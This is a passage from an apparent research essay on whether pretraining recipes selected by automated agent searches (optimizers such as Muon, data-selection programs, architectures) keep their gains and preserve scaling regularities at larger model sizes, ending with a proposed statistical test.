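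A search on small models could easily have missed Hyperball's benefit for Muon. In a version of the NanoGPT contest that counts training steps, Muon with Hyperball took 3,325 steps, the same as tuned ordinary Muon, and its loss was only 0.0008 lower. In the larger experiments, Hyperball started slightly behind and moved ahead only as the learning rate fell.

*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested the same approach with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs. It added rules for adjusting the learning rate to model depth and the number of training tokens, starting from one rate tuned on a 208-million-parameter model. At the largest scale, the new recipe was 1.58 times as compute-efficient as a strong Muon baseline, and its advantage had grown steadily with compute. But two architecture changes in the same experiments, gated attention and a new way of combining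 the parts of a mixture-of-experts model, reduced the loss by less as compute increased.

Muon's gain can shrink or hold steady as models grow, depending on the rules for setting its learning rate and weight decay. A scaling exponent therefore depends on those rules as well as the recipe. Most automated searches produce settings for one model size, so researchers must work out how to adjust them for larger models before they can measure the exponent.

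### Data selection at five model sizes

Agents can also search for better training data. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs to select 2.6 percent of the documents in ClimbMix, a collection of 400 billion tokens that Nvidia had already filtered. For each program, the researchers trained a model with 125 million parameters for about ten minutes, using four seeds. Of 1,200 programs, they kept the one with the best BPB and the one with the best CORE score, and used both unchanged to train larger models.

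| Parameters | BPB with random selection | Improvement, program chosen for BPB | Improvement, program chosen for CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.9484 | 0.0009 | −0.0045 |
| 286 million | 0.8477 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |
| 537 million | 0.7806 | 0.0004 | 0.0015 |
| 897 million | 0.7346 | −0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.7055 | −0.0010 | −0.0009 |

Meng and colleagues report that *AutoData* had the best BPB at four model sizes from 125 million to 897 million parameters. This result uses the better of two programs at each size, and neither program was ahead at all four. The program chosen for BPB had its largest advantage at the size used in the search and had lost it by 897 million parameters. The program chosen for CORE had clearly worse BPB than random selection at the search size but was ahead in the middle of the range. A search based only on BPB in the smallest model would have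 rejected it.

At 1.3 billion parameters, both differences are about as large as the variation between seeds, so it is unclear whether the programs did harm at that size. The improvements in CORE were not statistically significant. Random selection was also a hard baseline to beat, because the validation text came from the same filtered collection and a random sample resembles it closely. Three human-designed selection methods had worse BPB than random selection at every size.

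Rankings may transfer better than gains. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which a pretrained model learns from example instructions and answers. Their system searched for sequences of filters to apply to a fixed pool of 90,000 examples. Each search could test only 15 sequences because every test required fine-tuning and evaluating a model.

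The researchers then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on subsets selected with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The rankings of the subsets at the two sizes had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order. Wu and colleagues call this moderate similarity and treat the smaller model as an approximate guide. The comparison included both strong and weak subsets, which are easier to tell apart than several good ones. A small model may therefore be useful for discarding poor candidates but less reliable for choosing among good ones.

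### Promotion through a scaling ladder

Before using the winner of a short search in an expensive run, developers have good reason to train it at several increasing sizes under one rule, fit a curve to the results, and predict its loss in the large run. If the gain fades or the results don't follow a curve, they drop the recipe. This test, called a scaling ladder, supports a strong reply to the selection argument. Even if the search tends to pick exceptions, recipes must pass the test to reach the largest models, so those that do are more likely to extrapolate.

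The retests support part of this reply. A ladder that included one-hour runs would have screened out all six programs from *Auto-Research Arena*, at least until someone corrected their schedules. A ladder up to 1.2 billion parameters would have shown the gain shrinking in the optimizer benchmark, from 1.4× at 130 million parameters to 1.1× at 1.2 billion. A straight line through those two points on a log-log plot reaches 1×, or no gain, at about 3 billion.

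But a recipe can depart from the old trend and still be predictable. A recipe with a better scaling exponent has its own smooth curve, and developers would prefer it to one with a constant gain. A ladder therefore removes exceptions whose gains shrink with scale and favors those whose gains grow. If search produces recipes with better exponents, promoting them will make them more common in large runs. Developers would have measured the new slope by then, so their forecasts could still be accurate.

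A ladder can't promote a recipe the search has already rejected. Small experiments can miss gains that depend on scale, as the historical studies showed, and the *AutoData* program chosen for CORE is a recent example. Testing every candidate at larger sizes would help but would leave time for fewer. With 20 hours of processor time, Chen and colleagues could test 60 candidates for 20 minutes each or 12 candidates for 100 minutes each.

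The outcome of retesting at larger sizes also depends on how training settings are adjusted as the model grows. The results of Qiu and colleagues suggest that Muon would have passed such retests only with the right rule for scaling weight decay. Researchers have studied Muon for two years, but the right rule may be unknown for a component that an agent has just invented.

Prediction errors grow with the distance to the large run. Suppose a ladder measures a recipe's gain at two sizes that differ 100-fold in compute, and the large run will use 1,000 times the compute of the larger test. On a logarithmic scale, the straight-line prediction is

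predicted gain = 2.5 × gain at the larger size − 1.5 × gain at the smaller size

If each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 percent, the noise in the prediction is 0.5 × √(2.5² + 1.5²), or about 1.5 percent. Many of the changes that automated searches keep improve results by less than that. A ladder could show that a bundle of 20 changes works at scale, but not which of those changes help.

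The winner's curse also applies to the ladder. If 100 recipes go through this ladder and their true gains in the large run have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 percent, the recipe with the best prediction will appear to gain about 3.9 percent, but its true gain will average about 0.4 percent. Developers can correct the forecast by training the chosen recipe at one more size, larger than any used in the fit. The study of model growth did this with a run at eight times the previous compute.

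A trend that is straight across the whole ladder may still bend at larger sizes. Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and data was extrapolated from small experiments and worked poorly for the largest models. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* notes that larger runs routinely have sudden jumps in loss and extreme values inside the network, even with well-tuned settings. These problems may not appear at the sizes a ladder covers.

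The choice of metric also affects which changes pass a ladder. In the gated attention experiments, the loss benefit shrank with scale, but the change also removed spikes in the network's internal values. A ladder that tracked only loss might drop a change that keeps large runs stable. It might also promote an optimizer like Muon, which lowered loss at 1.2 billion parameters without improving the benchmark average.

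## Whether winning recipes break other regularities

A scaling ladder tests whether a recipe's loss stays predictable, but developers also rely on relations that a search never scores. For example, they assume that a model with lower pretraining loss will do better on other tests. The selection argument holds only if efficient recipes break such relations more often than ordinary recipes do. The evidence so far comes almost entirely from recipes that people designed, especially Muon.

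### A good loss forecast and a bad learning rate

*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) fitted scaling laws to two open architectures, Qwen3.5 and OLMo3, using runs of 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. The laws predict loss from model size, number of tokens, learning rate and batch size. For four models trained with up to ten times more compute, every prediction was within 0.5 percent of the measured loss.

They then trained a 1-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model 11 times with different learning rates and batch sizes. Each run used about 150 billion tokens, or about 130 per parameter, compared with about 10 per parameter in the longest ladder run at that size. The table shows the six runs with a batch of 4 million tokens. The score is an average over math, multiple-choice and question-answering tasks.

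| Learning rate | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 2.5138 | 2.5120 | 27.1 |
| 0.001 | 2.5140 | 2.5055 | 27.1 |
| 0.002 | 2.5190 | 2.4933 | 27.4 |
| 0.003 | 2.5256 | 2.4878 | 27.9 |
| 0.004 | 2.5328 | 2.4941 | 28.0 |
| 0.005 | 2.5400 | 2.4969 | 27.3 |

The law predicted loss well far outside the range it was fitted on, overpredicting all 11 losses but by only 1.02 percent on average. That error is still large for comparing recipes. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 1 percent difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 22 percent in compute, which is more than most automated searches have gained.

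The law failed to predict the best learning rate, which was about 3.6 times the predicted rate of about 0.0008. The run with the predicted rate and a batch of 4 million tokens had the highest loss of all 11. Across the 11 runs, the rank correlation between predicted and measured loss was −0.70, so runs with lower predicted loss tended to have higher measured loss.

An unusual recipe can't explain this failure, because all 11 runs used the same architecture, data and optimizer. The much longer training is a more likely cause, perhaps together with a different warmup. The winner's loss was also further below its forecast than the average run's, but selecting for low loss makes that likely with any recipe.

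Across all 11 runs, lower loss went with a higher score, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The run with the lowest loss did not have the highest score, but it was only 0.1 points behind. Individual benchmarks followed loss less closely. On each of seven other measures, one of two recipes with slightly higher loss beat the recipe with the lowest loss. Several of these scores were close to chance, so the differences may be noise.

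Architecture may have more effect on how well a model handles long texts. Before any long-text training, OLMo3 scored 69.4 on the RULER test with 4,000-token inputs and Qwen3.5 scored 65.1. With 64,000-token inputs, OLMo3 scored 2.7 and Qwen3.5 scored 17.5. These scores don't isolate the effect of architecture, because OLMo3 used settings tuned for Qwen3.5 and had less training compute. But *ArchSpace* also cites OlmPool, a study of 7-billion-parameter models in which short-text measures poorly predicted long-text ability. A search that trains only on short texts could therefore favor an architecture that performs poorly on long ones.

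### Test loss at a given training loss

The broadest evidence for stability comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They examined how a model's loss on one collection of text relates to its loss on downstream tests, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. A curve of this form fitted most recipes well:

L_test ≈ K·(L_train − E_train)^κ + E_test

Here E_train and E_test are loss floors, and K and κ are fitted constants. A change that only makes training more efficient moves the model further along the same curve, while one that affects how training carries over to other tasks produces a new curve.

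Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially. A Llama model with 417 million parameters had a lower average loss on general text when trained on a version of The Pile than on FineWeb-Edu (3.41 versus 3.58), but a higher average test loss (4.68 versus 4.04). Replacing Llama with Mamba had much less effect. Llama and Mamba had average test losses of 4.68 and 4.70 with The Pile, 4.78 and 4.75 with a third dataset, and 4.04 and 3.88 with FineWeb-Edu, where the gap was largest. Model size, context length and optimizer settings barely moved the curve.

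These results suggest that a search over architectures will usually preserve this relation, but a search over data may well change it. Even removing duplicates from The Pile shifted the curve slightly.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test Muon, and they excluded models trained with plain Adam because most failed to converge. They also mention a possible exception from earlier work, called stacking, which builds a deeper model from the layers of a smaller one during training. Stacking markedly changed how loss translated into downstream accuracy. It is a form of model growth, which also showed signs of a better scaling exponent. This family of recipes may therefore break two regularities at once, as the selection argument implies, but one family is not enough evidence of a pattern.

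Later work partly fills the gap for Muon. In 3-billion-parameter models, *Nexus* (2026) found that Muon raised average accuracy from 37.1 to 39.4 percent, mainly by lowering pretraining loss, which is consistent with the usual relation. But the paper's own training method roughly matched Muon on downstream tasks with almost the same pretraining loss as AdamW, so changing the optimization method can break the relation. In 130-million-parameter models, *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) found no downstream benefit from a loss advantage of 0.017. This is weak evidence either way, because average accuracies were 41.7 and 42.0 percent and most of the differences were within noise.

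### Performance after fine-tuning

Evidence against stability is stronger for fine-tuned models. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 30 million to 600 million parameters with Muon or AdamW, then fine-tuned them on four datasets. Fine-tuning can make a model forget earlier training, so they compared each model's best trade-offs between loss on the new task and loss on the kind of text used in pretraining. The study included nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs.

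Muon always had lower pretraining loss than AdamW. It also had a better trade-off after fine-tuning when pretraining data was limited, but AdamW overtook it with enough data. On StackMathQA, a collection of math questions, the crossover fell from 320 tokens per parameter in the smallest models to 10 in the largest. The Chinchilla rule is about 20 tokens per parameter, so the 600-million-parameter Muon model was already behind at an ordinary training length. AdamW also overtook Muon when the researchers chose the pretraining settings that gave the best results after fine-tuning.

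Li and colleagues explain the reversal with a measure of how robust each prediction is. They take the model's score for the correct token, subtract the average score of the wrong tokens, and divide by the spread of the wrong tokens' scores. A larger ratio means a disturbance is less likely to give a wrong token the highest score. Models trained with Muon had the larger ratio at small data budgets, and models trained with AdamW had it at large ones. In a simplified model of memory, they proved that one step of plain gradient descent gives a larger ratio than one step of Muon when there is enough data. The advantage approaches a factor of 3π/8, or about 1.18.

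This is the best evidence for the link that the selection argument depends on. Developers chose Muon mainly for its pretraining efficiency, and it departs from a relation that played no part in that choice. The departure also appears earlier in larger models. However, the largest model was small, and results depend on the task. In GPT-2 experiments that used the same optimizer for pretraining and fine-tuning, *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found Muon clearly better after fine-tuning on general instructions, slightly better on code and slightly worse on math.

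Familiar settings, such as learning rate and weight decay, can also break the relation between pretraining loss and performance after fine-tuning. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that lowering the learning rate at the end of pretraining improved pretraining results but worsened results after fine-tuning. Performance after fine-tuning had a correlation of −0.709 with sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upward when the weights change. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), the model with the best pretraining loss did not have the best loss after fine-tuning, and higher weight decay generally helped downstream performance. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that higher peak learning rates reduced sharpness in the direction of fine-tuning.

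A search that scores only pretraining loss could therefore produce models that adapt poorly just by tuning the schedule and weight decay very well, without finding any unfamiliar recipe. This weakens the selection argument's claim that exceptions come from unusual recipes, but makes its practical conclusion more plausible.

The best fine-tuning method may also depend on the recipe. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) found that models did best when fine-tuned with the optimizer used to pretrain them. Li and colleagues found this consistently for models pretrained with AdamW but not for those pretrained with Muon.

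### The shape of the loss curve

Another regularity is that loss curves from models of different sizes can have nearly the same shape. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained small Transformers of about 10 million to 80 million parameters on image data and chess games. They subtracted the loss floor from each curve, divided the result by its final value, and rescaled training length to 1. The curves for different sizes then nearly coincided. When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, the remaining differences between sizes were, for much of training, smaller than the differences between random seeds.

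A standard scaling law explains why. Suppose the loss above the floor is t^(−μ) + p^(−ν) after t tokens with p parameters, in suitable units. At the most efficient training length, the first term is r = ν/μ times the second. After a fraction x of training, the rescaled loss is

ℓ(x) = (r·x^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1)

This formula does not depend on model size. With ν = 0.34 and μ = 0.28, the loss above the floor is 1.50 times its final value a tenth of the way through training. If a new recipe raised μ by 10 percent, this ratio would be 1.54 at every model size. The new recipe's curves would still coincide with one another, so a recipe with a better exponent can pass this test. Their shape would differ slightly from that of the old recipe's curves, and comparing the two could reveal the change. The formula assumes a constant learning rate, so both recipes would need the same schedule for this comparison.

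Badly scaled settings break the pattern. When Qiu and colleagues used one learning rate for networks of every width, the curves separated even at small sizes where the final losses were almost identical. They suggest using the test to find changes that improve loss by the same factor at every size.

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, extended the result to language models with up to 3.9 billion parameters. The curves coincided when models shared a schedule, a number of tokens per parameter and a timescale

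τ = B/(η·λ·D)

where B is the batch size in tokens, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and D the number of training tokens. The timescale is roughly the fraction of training over which the optimizer averages its updates. Curves from Meta's Llama-2 family did not coincide, because its models differed in timescale and tokens per parameter. A mismatch can therefore come from the settings of an otherwise standard recipe. The test also has a practical use: in one run with 1.8 billion parameters, it exposed a numerical fault well before the raw loss began to rise.

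Some new recipes make a rule inapplicable rather than false. Muon with Hyperball has no weight decay, so τ is undefined for the weights it updates. Researchers would need to hold another quantity constant.

### What the model learns

Two models can have the same average loss but differ in which facts they have learned. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, a few of whom appeared often and most rarely. Training with either Muon or Adam gave nearly perfect accuracy on the people who appeared often, but Muon gave much better accuracy on the rare ones.

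The researchers attribute this to Muon's equal-sized updates in every direction, which keep common facts from dominating. In separate tests on web text, they applied Muon to only some parts of the network. Using it for the feed-forward blocks and the attention matrices that carry content gave about 94 percent of the full loss improvement, compared with about 9 percent when they used it only for the matrices that determine where the model attends. Earlier research had identified the first group of weights as the main store of facts.

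The biography test compares the optimizers at the same stage of training, so the model trained with Muon may have learned more rare facts partly because it had made more progress overall. A simplified one-layer experiment controls for this by comparing optimizers at equal loss. With Muon, the model still learned the facts evenly, while with a simplified version of Adam, the balance depended on how the model represented them. This is evidence that the optimizer affects what the model learns and not only how quickly it learns, although in this case the exception is beneficial.

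### Refitting the rules

When a new recipe breaks an old rule, researchers can often refit it, as they did when the Chinchilla rule replaced Kaplan's. This is a strong reply to the selection argument, because an exception causes little trouble once someone has measured it.

According to Xin, Microsoft tuned learning rate and weight decay jointly for MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, because good combinations of the two lie along a narrow diagonal. Microsoft found the best combination with the grid method that Xin later used in the retest of Muon-SW, and modeled how that combination changes with model size and tokens per parameter.

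The shared setting in that retest also came from Microsoft's rule, and it was too strong for such small models. Working alone with one modest processor, an Nvidia T4, Xin found the error and refitted the rule for both methods. The refit took 81 runs, using jobs that restarted automatically after interruptions. The refitted rule still overshot at the next size.

AI agents can reduce the human work involved by launching runs, repairing failures and fitting curves, but they don't remove the need for compute. In *ArchSpace*, one run at each of the five ladder budgets takes 1.44 × 10^20 FLOPs in total. Testing a single new architecture at five model sizes per budget, with 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each size, takes 80 times as much, or about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOPs, which is close to the compute used to train notable models in 2023.

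The rule for batch size seems to need less refitting than the rule for learning rate when the recipe changes. *ArchSpace* compared its rules with those from earlier studies, and the studies used different optimizers and schedules. For a fixed model, the best batch size grew with the amount of data with similar exponents, from 0.46 to 0.57. The exponent for the best learning rate ranged from −0.15 to 0.31, so the best rate rose with more data in some studies and fell in others.

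New coefficients may also not be enough if the formula has the wrong form. *ArchSpace* raised the sum of the usual law's model-size and data terms to a fitted power. This reduced the average error at the best settings from 0.48 to 0.13 percent for Qwen3.5 and from 0.62 to 0.11 percent for OLMo3.

Refitting can't help with a relation that nobody thinks to test. Developers had already used Muon in very large models by the time Li and colleagues reported the fine-tuning reversal in November 2026. An agent could have run those experiments much earlier, but only if someone had asked whether the optimizer affected fine-tuning.

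It also can't reveal a problem that occurs only at full scale. Developers using Muon in large mixture-of-experts models reported that attention scores could grow out of control. Wang and colleagues saw no such growth in their 160-million-parameter model, so a rule fitted to models of that size would have been based on runs without this instability.

### A direct test

A direct test would compare winning recipes from automated searches with a random sample of recipes from the same searches. Both groups should come from the agents' working proposals, so that the only planned difference is selection by score. Without the random sample, researchers couldn't tell whether selection favored exceptions or the agents proposed many of them.

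Researchers would choose the regularities before seeing any results:

| Relation | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Training loss and test loss | Distance from the original recipe's curve |
| Shape of loss curves | Mismatch between rescaled curves at several sizes |
| Rules for learning rate and weight decay | Extra loss from using the predicted settings |
| Pretraining loss and adaptability | Trade-off after fine-tuning, at equal pretraining loss |
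| Frequency and knowledge of facts | Accuracy on rare facts, at equal loss |
| Short-text and long-text ability | Long-text score, at equal short-text score |

A test of whether winning recipes break other regularities shouldn't count the compute frontier, because winners beat it by definition. Each recipe would need new seeds and equally careful tuning. Otherwise, winners with schedules fitted to a short horizon could look like exceptions. The test should also compare models at equal loss, because better recipes will otherwise be further along in training.

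The test would need many recipes if exceptions are rare. In one example from the mixture model, 1.5 percent of all candidates broke a regularity, compared with 8.7 percent of the strictest winners. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 percent significance level, the test would need about 145 recipes in each group. Measuring how far each recipe departs from the regularity, instead of only whether it does, could reduce that number.

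Researchers should measure every departure from these regularities before and after refitting. If winning recipes broke more regularities than random recipes before refitting but not after, selection would mainly increase the amount of tuning needed. If the difference remained, developers would have reason to distrust forecasts for recipes found by search, even after careful tuning. If both groups departed equally often before and after refitting, the selection argument would fail for the regularities tested.
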